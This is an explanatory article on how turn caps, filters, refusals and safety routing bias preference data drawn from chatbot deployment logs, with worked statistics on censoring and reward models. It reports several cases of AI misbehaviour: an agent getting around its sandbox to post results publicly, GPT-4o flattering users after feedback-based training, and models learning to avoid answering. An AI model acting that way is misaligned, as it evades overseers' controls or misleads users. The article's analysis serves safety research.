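# Bias in preference training on deployment logs shaped by earlier safety measures

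## How do records of real use become training data for preferences?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model inside a product. The company that runs the product usually keeps a deployment log, which records what users typed, what the system answered and how the users reacted. It may train later versions of the model on part of that log. This section is about preference data, the part of the log that records which response people preferred or how they reacted to a single response.

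Every deployment log records a model operating with filters, usage limits and design choices already in place. Any such measure is an intervention if it changes what users can ask, what the model shows or what the company records. For example, in early 2023 Microsoft gave its Bing chatbot a turn cap, a limit on the number of exchanges in one conversation. If a measure prevents a failure, the logs don't record that failure, so the next model may train on conversations in which it hardly occurs.

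### Turning preferences into training

Developers cannot write down a formula for a good answer, so they estimate one from people's choices. The estimate takes the form of a reward model, which scores responses after training on preference data. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction: developers add a small output layer to a language model, so that it returns a single number for a prompt and a response together. The link between these numbers and human choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

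$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses score 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the first is chosen is about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same result, because the probability depends only on the difference. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all recorded pairs. For a single pair, this loss is about 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 when it scores one point lower. If a kind of response never appears in the pairs, the reward model's score for it is extrapolated from other kinds.

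The scores then guide further training, usually by reinforcement learning. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely. Developers also subtract a penalty from the reward for drifting from the starting model, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it trained on.

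Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the best solution to the penalised problem ties each reward to a ratio of probabilities: how likely the trained model $\pi$ is to write response $y$ to prompt $x$, divided by how likely the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is. A leftover term depends on the prompt alone, and it cancels because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences. If $\rho(y)$ stands for the ratio of probabilities, the loss for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ becomes

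$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Both methods depend on the same recorded preferences, and an error in those preferences passes into the model by either route.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user knowingly gives, such as a thumbs-up, a score out of five or a choice between two answers shown side by side. Implicit feedback is behaviour that someone else interprets as a judgement, such as copying the answer, asking the system to regenerate it, rephrasing the question or leaving.

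OpenAI used explicit feedback from ChatGPT users in an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025, adding a reward signal built from their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and the company began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting such behaviour.

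Implicit signals are far more plentiful but much harder to interpret, because a user who leaves may have found the answer or given up. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, a small controlled study, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 crowdworkers over 1,336 questions. These signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%. Ordinary logs contain no gaze data, so most researchers work from the text of the user's next message. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried this on two public sets of conversations. Using the content of the feedback as well as its tone improved results on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

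Logs often contain no user reaction to a failure. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to annotate 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT and identified failures in 62,557 of them. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of those, the failure was visible in 12%, and the rest were mixed. These labels come from an AI model, though a second AI annotator agreed with 94% of them. Reactions are missing partly because some people ask one question and leave. Among failed conversations with more than one user turn, 50% had no overt sign of a problem.

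### One message on its way to the training set

Suppose a user asks, in the fifteenth exchange of a conversation about housework, which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. The log would not contain this question if a turn cap had ended the conversation earlier, and a user who was disappointed with the product the week before might not have come back to ask it.

Next, a filter screens the input. According to Microsoft's documentation for its content filter, a prompt in a blocked category returns an error instead of a reply. The log may then contain the prompt without a reply, or no record at all. If the user rewords the prompt and tries again, the second attempt can look like an ordinary first attempt.

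If the message passes, the system chooses a model. When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, a router sent each query to a fast model or a slower reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, and smaller versions took over once a user reached the usage limit. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* reports that the company continuously trained the router on signals such as users' switches between models. If the log doesn't record which model produced an answer, developers can attribute a complaint about that answer to the wrong model.

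The chosen model drafts a reply under a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator supplies and the user normally does not see. A company can change this prompt quickly. Late on the Sunday after the GPT-4o update, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, a day before it started the full rollback. The same underlying model behaved differently in conversations before and after that change.

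A second filter then checks the output. Microsoft's filter can withhold a finished reply. Anthropic's *Streaming refusals* explains that a classifier on the company's developer platform can stop a reply partway through. The developer must then remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the classifier, or clear the conversation's history. A later version of the page, *Handle streaming refusals*, also covers sending the request to a fallback model. The record of the cleaning question could therefore contain a partial reply, or a complete answer from a different model, followed by a conversation that no longer includes the turn that triggered the classifier.

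The interface shows users whatever is left, and its design affects how they react. Lambert observes that users can think a model less intelligent if it replies too fast. Most users give no rating, and a thumbs-down from those who do may be a reaction to the speed or the layout.

Consent settings and retention rules can remove whole conversations. Curators then drop what looks useless or noisy from the rest, and some simplify what they keep. In several projects, annotators marked how strongly they preferred one answer, but before training the developers reduced these ratings to which answer was better. Training software also limits the length of each example, so a conversation of fifteen exchanges may lose its beginning or be left out entirely.

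### WildReward, a pipeline in public view

Companies rarely publish these steps. Academic researchers have built a comparable pipeline on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Its creators offered free access to the models through web applications on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, to users who agreed to the release of their conversations. The sample therefore consists of people who found a research page and were willing to have their conversations published. The creators stored the text with timestamps, request headers, the user's country and state, and a scrambled version of the IP address. The original release has 1,039,785 conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, mostly with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.

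A larger version, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025 but is less tidy. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, reports huge late spikes in the number of daily conversations and addresses, so it uses only conversations from before September 2024.

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) extracted 186,000 training examples from WildChat-4.8M, each with a conversation history, a question, a response and a quality label for the response. They based the label on the user's next message. In a preliminary sample of 10,000 such messages, 82% expressed no clear opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% positive. An AI model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted the users' messages into five classes: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral ambiguity, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. The researchers discarded whatever stayed neutral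 and numbered the other four classes from 1 to 4.

In between, the researchers made two corrections. First, they relabelled a neutral message as positive if it closely resembled a positive one within two turns of it, which added about 12,310 examples. Their evidence for this rule was a check of 20 cases, 90% of which fitted. Second, because users often complain when a model correctly declines a dangerous request, they had the AI model find and correct about 572 such cases.

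Those 572 labels, which recorded reactions to one safety behaviour, are roughly 0.3% of the data, but they were enough to reverse a reward model's scoring of refusals. When Peng and colleagues retrained the smaller of their two reward models without the correction, its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on test pairs where refusing a sensitive request was the right choice. On harmless requests, where the helpful answer was right, its accuracy rose from 72.0% to 97.0%.

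Because the labels grade single responses, the researchers did not use the Bradley–Terry loss. Their model estimates the probability that the label $y$ exceeds each of the levels 1, 2 and 3, and the score is one plus the sum of these probabilities:

$$R(x) = 1 + P(y>1 \mid x) + P(y>2 \mid x) + P(y>3 \mid x).$$

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 would give a score of 2.6.

The resulting reward model is competitive with conventional ones, though unevenly, which shows that the log contained a usable signal about preferences. The larger version, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69.7% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models judge substance rather than style. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On the older RewardBench, it scored 86.0%, behind seven of the eight. The researchers also used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with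 a version of DPO that generates fresh responses during training. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when trained with a conventional reward model. When the researchers sampled the responses beforehand, the average rose only to 58.6.

These benchmarks do not cover the data that the pipeline removed. The researchers kept only English and Chinese, and removed questions that needed images, outside documents or tools such as web search. They also dropped questions of fewer than five words, answers of fewer than ten words, and every case with a history of more than 20 turns, reasoning that long histories probably contain much irrelevant material. That last rule works like a turn cap applied after the fact. Even if the product allowed a long conversation that eventually went wrong, the reward model would not be trained on the late failure. Their rules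 did not exclude data by date, so the irregular later months of WildChat-4.8M remained eligible.

The choice of signal excludes further data. If the label comes from the user's next message, the last reply in every conversation goes unlabelled. In the sample that Potts and Sudhof studied, 63% of conversations had only one user turn, so they would provide no labels at all. The most common type of invisible failure they found was a conversation that ended abruptly and without explanation.

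Some labels reflect gpt-oss-120b's own judgment rather than a user's reaction. When a message was unclear, the instructions allowed the model to judge the response itself and mark it as positive or as a rejection. This is hard to reconcile with the stated policy of defaulting to neutral, and the published counts do not separate these labels from those based on user reactions.

### Describing what a log leaves out

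*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) applies statisticians' vocabulary for such gaps to language models. The logging policy is the whole system that was running when the log was made: model, filters, routing and interface. GPT-4o counts as one logging policy before OpenAI's Sunday change to the system prompt and another after it.

Selection bias is error caused by systematic differences between the recorded cases and the cases one wants to learn about. Suppose 700 of 1,000 users are satisfied and all of them leave a rating, while half of the 300 dissatisfied users close the window without leaving one. Then 82% of the users who left ratings are satisfied, compared with 70% of all users.

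Confounding occurs when a common cause affects both the intervention and the outcome, which makes their association misleading. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a router that sends harder questions to a larger model. With invented numbers, the large model might solve 60% of hard questions and 95% of easy ones, and the small model 40% and 90%. If nine-tenths of the large model's questions are hard and nine-tenths of the small model's are easy, the logged success rates are 63.5% for the large model and 85% for the small one. The large model is better on both kinds of question but looks worse in the log, because difficulty affected both the routing and the result.

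A fair comparison needs a counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same conversation under a different model or intervention. When a hard question went to the large model, the counterfactual is the answer the small model would have given, which nobody observed. Whether the log can stand in for that answer depends on the propensity, the probability that a case received a given treatment or entered the record. If the router sends one hard question in ten to the small model, the propensity is 0.1, and those cases can represent the rest. If it sends none, the propensity is zero, and the small model's answers to hard questions lie outside the support, the set of cases the logging policy had some chance of producing. Under a strict cap of ten turns, any eleventh turn is also outside the support.

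A log shows how a model behaved inside a protected product. For training, developers need to know how the model itself behaves, including how it would answer the cleaning question in the fifteenth exchange if no filter cut off the answer and no router passed the question to another model, because the next version may run with different protections or none. The central question is whether a log can supply that knowledge. Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability, meaning whether the data determine the answer when combined with assumptions that someone is willing to state and defend. More data alone does not solve the problem. Frauen and colleagues give the example of an AI judge that favours long answers, where more judged examples give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

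## How does a limit on conversation length change what the logs can show?

Microsoft capped the number of turns in conversations with Bing's chatbot in February 2023, within days of opening it to a limited group of testers. After the first week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a series of blog posts for these testers, reported that 71% of them had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up. It also reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or respond in a tone its designers did not intend. Microsoft said this happened because long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model tended to reflect the tone of the user's messages. In one exchange, which Fortune (2023) relayed from the Washington Post, the chatbot described itself as "betrayed and angry" when the user turned out to be a journalist.

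On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. The system cleared the context after each session. Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But a small share of conversations can still contain most of the failures. The cap also removed turns 6 to 14, although Microsoft had reported trouble only in sessions of 15 or more questions.

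The following week, in *The new Bing and Edge*, Microsoft wrote that such long and intricate sessions were "not something we would typically find with internal testing". Microsoft had opened the preview partly to find them, but the cap now prevented new ones. However, Engadget's *Microsoft is already reversing some of the limits* reported two researchers' findings that public tests in India four months earlier had already produced similarly odd results in long sessions.

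Testers asked for longer chats, and Microsoft raised the limits in steps. Microsoft's own posts describe the first two increases, and news reports by Neowin (2023) and Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* describe most of the later ones.

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Microsoft |
| The following week | 6 | 60 | Microsoft |
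| 24 February | 6 | 100 | Neowin |
| About 4 March | 8 | 100 | Neowin |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | Neowin |
| Mid-March | 15 | 150 | Windows Central |
| Later in March | 20 | 200 | Neowin |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | Neowin |

Microsoft changed the system as well as the cap. According to gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*, the model had sometimes failed to distinguish its own answers from search results and users' questions, and Microsoft added a tagging system to keep them apart. Neowin reported that Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible, called a new version of the prompt a prerequisite for raising the turn limit. If the longer sessions in March went better than those in early February, we cannot tell from the log alone how much of the improvement came from these changes.

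No known source shows whether or how Microsoft used these conversations in training. Microsoft's April 2023 document on its approach to safety, *The new Bing*, lists the cap as a remedy for "conversational drift". It also states that the company used collected data only to provide the service and relevant advertisements. The case is therefore a guide to what a capped log contains, but it is not evidence of what any model learned from one.

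### How much risk a short log can miss

Invented numbers show how large the gap can be. Suppose the chance of a serious failure is 0.1% on each of turns 1 to 5, 0.5% on each of turns 6 to 15 and 3% on each of turns 16 to 20. A conversation avoids failure only if every turn does, so the probability that an uncapped 20-turn conversation fails is

$$1 - 0.999^5 \times 0.995^{10} \times 0.97^5 \approx 18.7\%.$$

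A session capped at five turns fails 0.5% of the time. If the user splits the same task into four fresh five-turn sessions, and each restart returns the risk to its starting level, the probability of at least one failure is $1 - 0.999^{20}$, or about 2%.

The cap reduced this user's risk from 18.7% to 2%. But a developer who sees only the capped log and assumes that the risk stays at 0.1% per turn will also predict 2% for an uncapped 20-turn conversation, about a ninth of the true risk.

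Microsoft's figures on typical conversation length offer limited reassurance. With the same numbers as above, if 95% of conversations last five turns and 5% last twenty, the long ones account for about two-thirds of all failures.

### Censoring

Statisticians call this problem censoring: observation ends before the event of interest has occurred. In a medical trial, a patient who is still alive when the trial closes has a censored survival time. Similarly, a chatbot conversation that reaches a five-turn cap without failing is censored at turn 5. The log shows that no failure occurred in the first five turns, but it can't show what would have happened on the sixth.

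Survival analysis handles censored records by working turn by turn. If $T$ is the turn on which a conversation first fails, its hazard at turn $t$ is the probability of failing there, given that it has not failed before:

$$h(t) = \Pr(T = t \mid T \ge t).$$

The Kaplan–Meier method estimates each hazard as the number of failures at that turn, $d_i$, divided by the number of conversations still under way, $n_i$. It then multiplies the chances of getting through each turn:

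$$\hat{S}(t) = \prod_{i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

The result, $\hat{S}(t)$, is the estimated probability of reaching the end of turn $t$ without a failure. A censored conversation counts in $n_i$ only up to the turn where it stopped.

Suppose a company randomly caps 6,000 conversations at five turns and lets another 4,000 run to twenty, with the risks given above. About 50 of the 10,000 will fail in the first five turns, and about 729 of the longer ones will fail later. Dividing all failures by all conversations gives 7.8%, which describes neither group. The Kaplan–Meier estimate gives the correct 20-turn risk, 18.7%, because it leaves the capped conversations out of the calculation after turn five.

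Researchers already apply these methods to language models. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) measures the round at which a model under adversarial questioning first abandons a correct answer, in conversations of at most eight turns. In *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), the event is the first turn on which a safety score falls below a threshold, and dialogues that are still safe after ten turns count as censored. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) follows AI agents for up to 20 steps and also reports the average number of steps survived within that limit, which requires no assumptions about later steps. In all three studies, the researchers fixed the maximum length in advance, so the cutoff did not depend on how a particular conversation was going.

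### Why the conversation stopped

Kaplan–Meier assumes that the conversations censored at each turn would have faced the same later risk as the ones that continue. Whether that is true depends on why they stopped.

A fixed cap satisfies the assumption for the turns it allows. If the cap stops every conversation at turn 5, the estimate is valid up to turn 5 and undefined from turn 6 on. Weighting cannot extend the estimate further, because the log contains no later turns to weight.

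Random stopping does less damage. If a server fault cuts off conversations regardless of their content, the ones that continue are still representative. Estimates for later turns just have wider margins of error because they are based on fewer cases.

The assumption fails when conversations stop because they are going badly. Suppose 1,000 conversations have finished turn 15. Half are going badly and have a 5% risk of failure on the next turn, while the other half are going well and have a 1% risk, so the average is 3%. Then 400 conversations stop. If they are a random selection, the average risk among the remaining 600 is still 3%. If all 400 were going badly, it falls to 1.7%, and turn 16 looks safer in the log than it is. If all 400 were going well and stopped because the users had what they needed, it rises to 4.3%, and turn 16 looks riskier than it is.

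Developers can correct for this if the log records how each conversation was going. They estimate the risk separately for conversations going well and those going badly, then weight the two estimates equally because each group was originally half of the total. This works only if at least some of the conversations going badly continued.

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end chats with persistently harmful or abusive users, mainly as a precaution in case AI systems have welfare that matters (*Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset*, 2025). The models may use it only as a last resort, after several attempts at redirection have failed, or when a user asks them to end the chat. In October 2026 Anthropic added a ban on sustained, needless abuse of its models to its usage policy. The policy calls this ability the "primary enforcement mechanism", as quoted in Geo News'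 *Anthropic's new policy allows Claude to end abusive conversations* (2026). Sood's *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (2026) reports that the ban covers extreme and deliberate abuse but not ordinary frustration, criticism or legitimate testing.

Few conversations end this way, and Anthropic expects the vast majority of users never to notice the feature. Those that do are mostly hostile exchanges in which the model has already refused several times, so the log contains few examples of how the model behaves under further pressure. Anthropic also directs the models not to end a chat when the user may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, so those conversations can continue while abusive ones stop. As a result, the longest conversations in the log will cover a different mix of topics than they would have without the feature.

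A user can also continue an ended chat by editing an earlier message, which starts a new branch. If the developer keeps only the latest branch, the record will show a calmer conversation and no sign that the chat was ended. To study these cases, the developer can treat the ending as an outcome, distinct from a conversation that happened to stop.

Other limits fall between a fixed cap and a response to content. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions. Session length triggers the suggestion, but the user decides whether to follow it, and someone in distress may decide differently from someone debugging code. Daily limits mainly affect heavy users. Bing's first daily limit was 50 turns, so the log could contain at most ten full sessions per user per day.

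### What happens in long conversations

The steep rise in risk in the invented example is an assumption, and the evidence since 2025 supports it better for some kinds of failure than for others.

The best-known experiment found a large effect that begins almost immediately. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions, for tasks such as coding and arithmetic, into pieces. One problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only when he will be ready for a snowball fight, and later messages supply the numbers one at a time. Another language model played the user. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, models performed 39% worse on average than when they received the whole instruction at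 once.

Rewording explains little of this loss, because the models kept 95% of their original performance when the researchers put all the pieces into a single message. Scores in the best tenth of runs fell by 16%, but bad runs declined more, so the gap between good and bad runs on the same instruction more than doubled. The models tended to guess at missing details, offer a full solution too early and then rely on it.

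In a smaller test, Laban and colleagues divided 31 instructions into anywhere from two to eight pieces. Two pieces were enough to cause the problem, and more pieces made little further difference. A log with a five-turn cap would therefore still contain many failures of this type. Some failures in real use also occur within five turns. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) collects WildChat conversations of two to five turns in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable and a later one broke a requirement. The researchers chose the conversations for that pattern, so the collection shows that such failures occur but not how often.

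Newer models have the same weakness. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the split-instruction test on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.137 to 0.224, and the model that scored best on complete instructions did not have the smallest fall.

The researchers then tested whether the models' own earlier replies were partly responsible. They replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages unchanged and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577, but there were large effects in both directions. On tasks scored as right or wrong, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Replacing the replies helped when the model had to call software functions and hurt when it had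 to write code. In a smaller subset, padding the replacements to the length of the original replies made almost no difference, so shorter text does not explain the result.

Researchers disagree about the cause of the decline. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to a gap between what users mean and how models interpret them, and reports that a method for closing this gap substantially reduces the decline. If this explanation is right, the number of turns matters less than how much the user has left unsaid, and a cap on conversation length might worsen the decline by discouraging clarification.

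Safety behaviour seems to weaken as conversations get longer. In August 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, the model might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned intent, but give an answer that violated its safeguards after many messages over a long period. OpenAI gave no failure rates, but its account draws on experience with a deployed product. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) also found that the share of safe replies declined over the course of simulated conversations, some of which ran past 100 turns.

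OpenAI has since reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, challenging conversations, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes later changes that improved safe responses in long test conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The company designed these conversations to be difficult, so the figures do not measure the failure rate in ordinary use.

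Drift in style is less predictable. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) instructed three models to be sarcastic or cold and followed them for 100 turns. The sarcastic versions became less adversarial and the cold ones warmer, as each model moved back towards its default style. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined long coding sessions with 23 models from ten organisations. Some drifted from their usual assistant persona almost at once and others after tens of steps, while one barely changed. The same cap would therefore hide most of the drift in one model and little of it in another, so developers cannot safely assume that risk will change over a conversation in a new model as it did in an old one.

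OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the clearest example from real use. It describes limited internal use of an AI agent, a model built to work by itself for very long periods. The agent took unwanted actions that the company's existing evaluations had missed, such as getting around the restrictions of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it ran, to post results on a public website. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these incidents, and concluded that evaluations should match the length of real tasks. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training the new model on this ability kept it aligned for longer.

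### What a reward model has to guess

A reward model trained only on sessions of up to five turns has to extrapolate its score for any reply that follows more than four exchanges. Let $x$ be the conversation prefix, the part of the conversation before the response, and let $y$ be the response. Take a reward model $r(x, y)$ that fits the log well, and define another:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + c \cdot g(x, y),$$

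where $g$ is zero whenever the prefix contains four or fewer complete exchanges. The two models give identical scores to every response in the log, so their training loss is the same for any value of $c$.

On longer conversations, $r$ and $r'$ can predict opposite preferences. Suppose a user is angry on turn 16, and $r$ scores a calm reply 2 and a hostile one 1, so it predicts that people would choose the calm reply 73% of the time. If $g$ equals 1 for hostile replies late in a conversation and $c$ is 3, $r'$ scores the hostile reply 4, and the prediction for the calm one falls to 12%. We cannot use the capped log to rule out $r'$, so the reward model's scores on turn 16 depend on its starting weights and the details of training.

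In practice the guess may be good, because users dislike hostile replies in short sessions too, and a language model may carry that pattern over to longer ones. Transfer is less dependable when the quality of a reply depends on the long history itself. For instance, a reply can look fine alone but repeat an answer from ten turns earlier, or ignore an instruction from the first message. Li and colleagues found that removing earlier replies helped on some tasks and hurt on others, which suggests that no simple rule about earlier replies will work. The log also lacks examples of a model correcting itself late in a conversation after going wrong.

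### How users adapt

A cap that users know about also changes the turns before the limit is reached. Soon after setting the limit at six turns, Microsoft added a turn counter and stoplights below each reply, showing how close the user was to the limit. Someone with two turns left has reason to combine several questions in one message and skip clarifications. The first five turns of a capped session then differ from those of an open-ended one, even if the model is the same.

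Some users start a new chat with a summary of the old one. Laban and colleagues recommend doing this when a conversation has gone wrong, and having the model write the summary. They note that users of the coding tool Cursor already advise one another to start new conversations often. In the log, the new chat looks like a first turn with an unusually detailed request, although it continues earlier work. If the summary repeats a mistake from the first chat, the resulting failure will count as an early one. The 2% figure for four fresh sessions would then be too low, because it assumes that each restart resets the risk.

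Raising a cap can also produce irregular records. When Microsoft raised its limit to 30 turns in June 2023, users could continue conversations that had reached the old limit, according to its release notes. Users chose which ones to continue, presumably those still worth pursuing, and a newer system wrote the later turns. A developer who treated these as ordinary 30-turn conversations would be combining two logging policies in one record.

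OpenAI found that a request can seem harmless unless it is read alongside subtle signs of harmful intent in an earlier chat. It responded by having a separate model write short "safety summaries", which ChatGPT can use in later conversations when there is a serious concern. In OpenAI's tests across multiple conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. A training set that stores each session separately omits the connection between the earlier signs and the later request, and a cap that splits one long conversation into several makes this happen more often.

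## What do filters, refusals and rerouting remove from the record or mislabel?

Filters and routers act on content, so the gaps they leave fall mainly on dangerous requests, harmful drafts and users in distress, whereas a turn cap ends conversations at the same length whatever the topic. They can also change or replace a reply, so that the user sees something other than the normal output of the model named in the log. A user who clicks thumbs-down may be reacting to a block, a substitute model or a hidden instruction, and a developer who trains on that click has to work out which.

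### Input filters and refusals

When an input filter blocks a message, the log can store the message, the time and the category that triggered the block, but no answer from the model. Developers can't learn from this record whether the model would have declined sensibly, given dangerous instructions or helped with a question that the filter had misclassified.

The user's reaction can easily be attached to the wrong reply. Suppose a nurse asks how two drugs interact and gets a good answer, then asks what dose of the second would be fatal. The filter returns an error, and the nurse complains that the tool is useless. If the log does not store the error as a reply, a pipeline like that of Peng and colleagues, which labels each reply by the user's next message, would count the complaint against the good answer.

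A refusal is a sample of the model's own behaviour. But if the product shows the same sentence for refusals and filter blocks, the blocks look like refusals in the log, and the model seems more cautious than it is. A developer could then conclude that the model no longer needs the filter.

Even a correctly identified refusal can be hard to interpret, because a model that fails to answer may be careful or merely incapable. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited a public preference dataset from Anthropic. For the part of it that concerns harm, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and then identified the more harmful of two. The auditors read about 4,200 of the conversations that had won as less harmful:

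- In 11.8%, the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the subject was harmful.
- In 44.5%, the model simply failed to perform, for example by writing nonsense or repeating the question.
- In 43.7%, the reply was harmful and had won only because the alternative was worse.

These were paid workers rather than ordinary users, but a product log that marks replies only as safe or unsafe is ambiguous in the same way. Chehbouni and colleagues warn that models trained on such preferences may learn to optimise for not answering.

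### Output filters

An output filter can replace the model's draft with a standard message. The developer must then choose which text to store as the model's reply. If the log keeps the standard message, the next model may train on text that the previous model never wrote. If the log keeps the draft, it pairs the draft with the user's reaction to the standard message, so a user's irritation at that message becomes a low score for text the user never saw. The low score happens to be appropriate if the draft was harmful, but if the filter blocked a good answer by mistake, the reward model learns to penalise good answers.

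Leaving blocked replies out of the log avoids this mislabelling but distorts the number and kind of failures it contains. Suppose a model writes 1,000,000 replies, of which 9,000 are blatantly harmful and 1,000 subtly harmful, and the filter blocks 99% of the blatant ones and 20% of the subtle ones.

| Type of reply | Written by the model | Caught by the filter | Delivered to users |
|---|---|---|---|
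| Blatantly harmful | 9,000 | 8,910 | 90 |
| Subtly harmful | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
| Harmless | 990,000 | 0 | 990,000 |

The delivered record contains 890 harmful replies out of 990,890, so the apparent failure rate falls from 1% to about 0.09%. The mix also changes, from 90% blatant among the harmful drafts to 90% subtle among the harmful replies in the record. A reviewer would expect to find about 90 blatant cases and 10 subtle ones in a random sample of 10,000 drafts, but only about one blatant case and eight subtle ones in 10,000 delivered replies.

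The record of delivered responses is also a poor guide to whether the next model is safer. If that model writes 900 blatantly harmful drafts instead of 9,000, and nothing else changes, its total harmful drafts fall by 81%, from 10,000 to 1,900, but the number delivered falls by only 9%, from 890 to 809. If the blatant drafts double instead, total harmful drafts rise by 90% and the number delivered rises by only 10%.

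When a product shows users two replies side by side, the filter has already removed most of the blatantly harmful drafts, so few of the resulting preference pairs contrast one with a safe reply. Data from paid testers can supply some of the missing pairs.

Real filters also block harmless drafts. If this one blocked 0.5% of the 990,000 harmless drafts, a developer who labeled every blocked draft "harmful" would mislabel 4,950 of them, or 35%.

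### Safety routing

A safety router sends sensitive messages to a different model from the one that would normally answer. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI said its tests showed that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are more resistant to adversarial prompts.

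The company was testing the router by the end of that month. Willison (2025), a software developer and AI blogger, quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explaining that the router worked message by message, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. The Decoder reported that users had identified a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety". It also noted that Turley's description covered sensitive and emotional topics in general, not only acute distress. A message about a bereavement might have stayed with the default model under the narrower rule and gone to another model under the broader one.

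A log that records which model wrote each reply still lacks the default model's answers to the messages that the router moved. The sensitive messages that the router misses still reach the default model, but they are not typical of sensitive messages. Suppose 10,000 messages come from people in distress, and the router moves the 9,000 with clear signs of it. The default model would answer 10% of those badly, and it answers 2% of the other 1,000 badly. Its log shows a failure rate of 2% on these messages, but without the router the rate would be 9.2%. If the model instead handles faint signs of distress worst, the log overstates the failure rate.

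Users may also blame the wrong model. Turley was responding to strong reactions from people who used GPT-4o. Someone who chose that model and got an unexpectedly formal reply might click thumbs-down without knowing another model had written it. Recording which model wrote each reply prevents that error, but it doesn't show whether the user disliked the answer or the switch.

After rerouting ends, the default model continues a conversation that another model partly wrote. If it responds well to a distressed user, it may be imitating the other model's replies. A rating of the whole conversation covers both models' replies.

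### System-prompt patches

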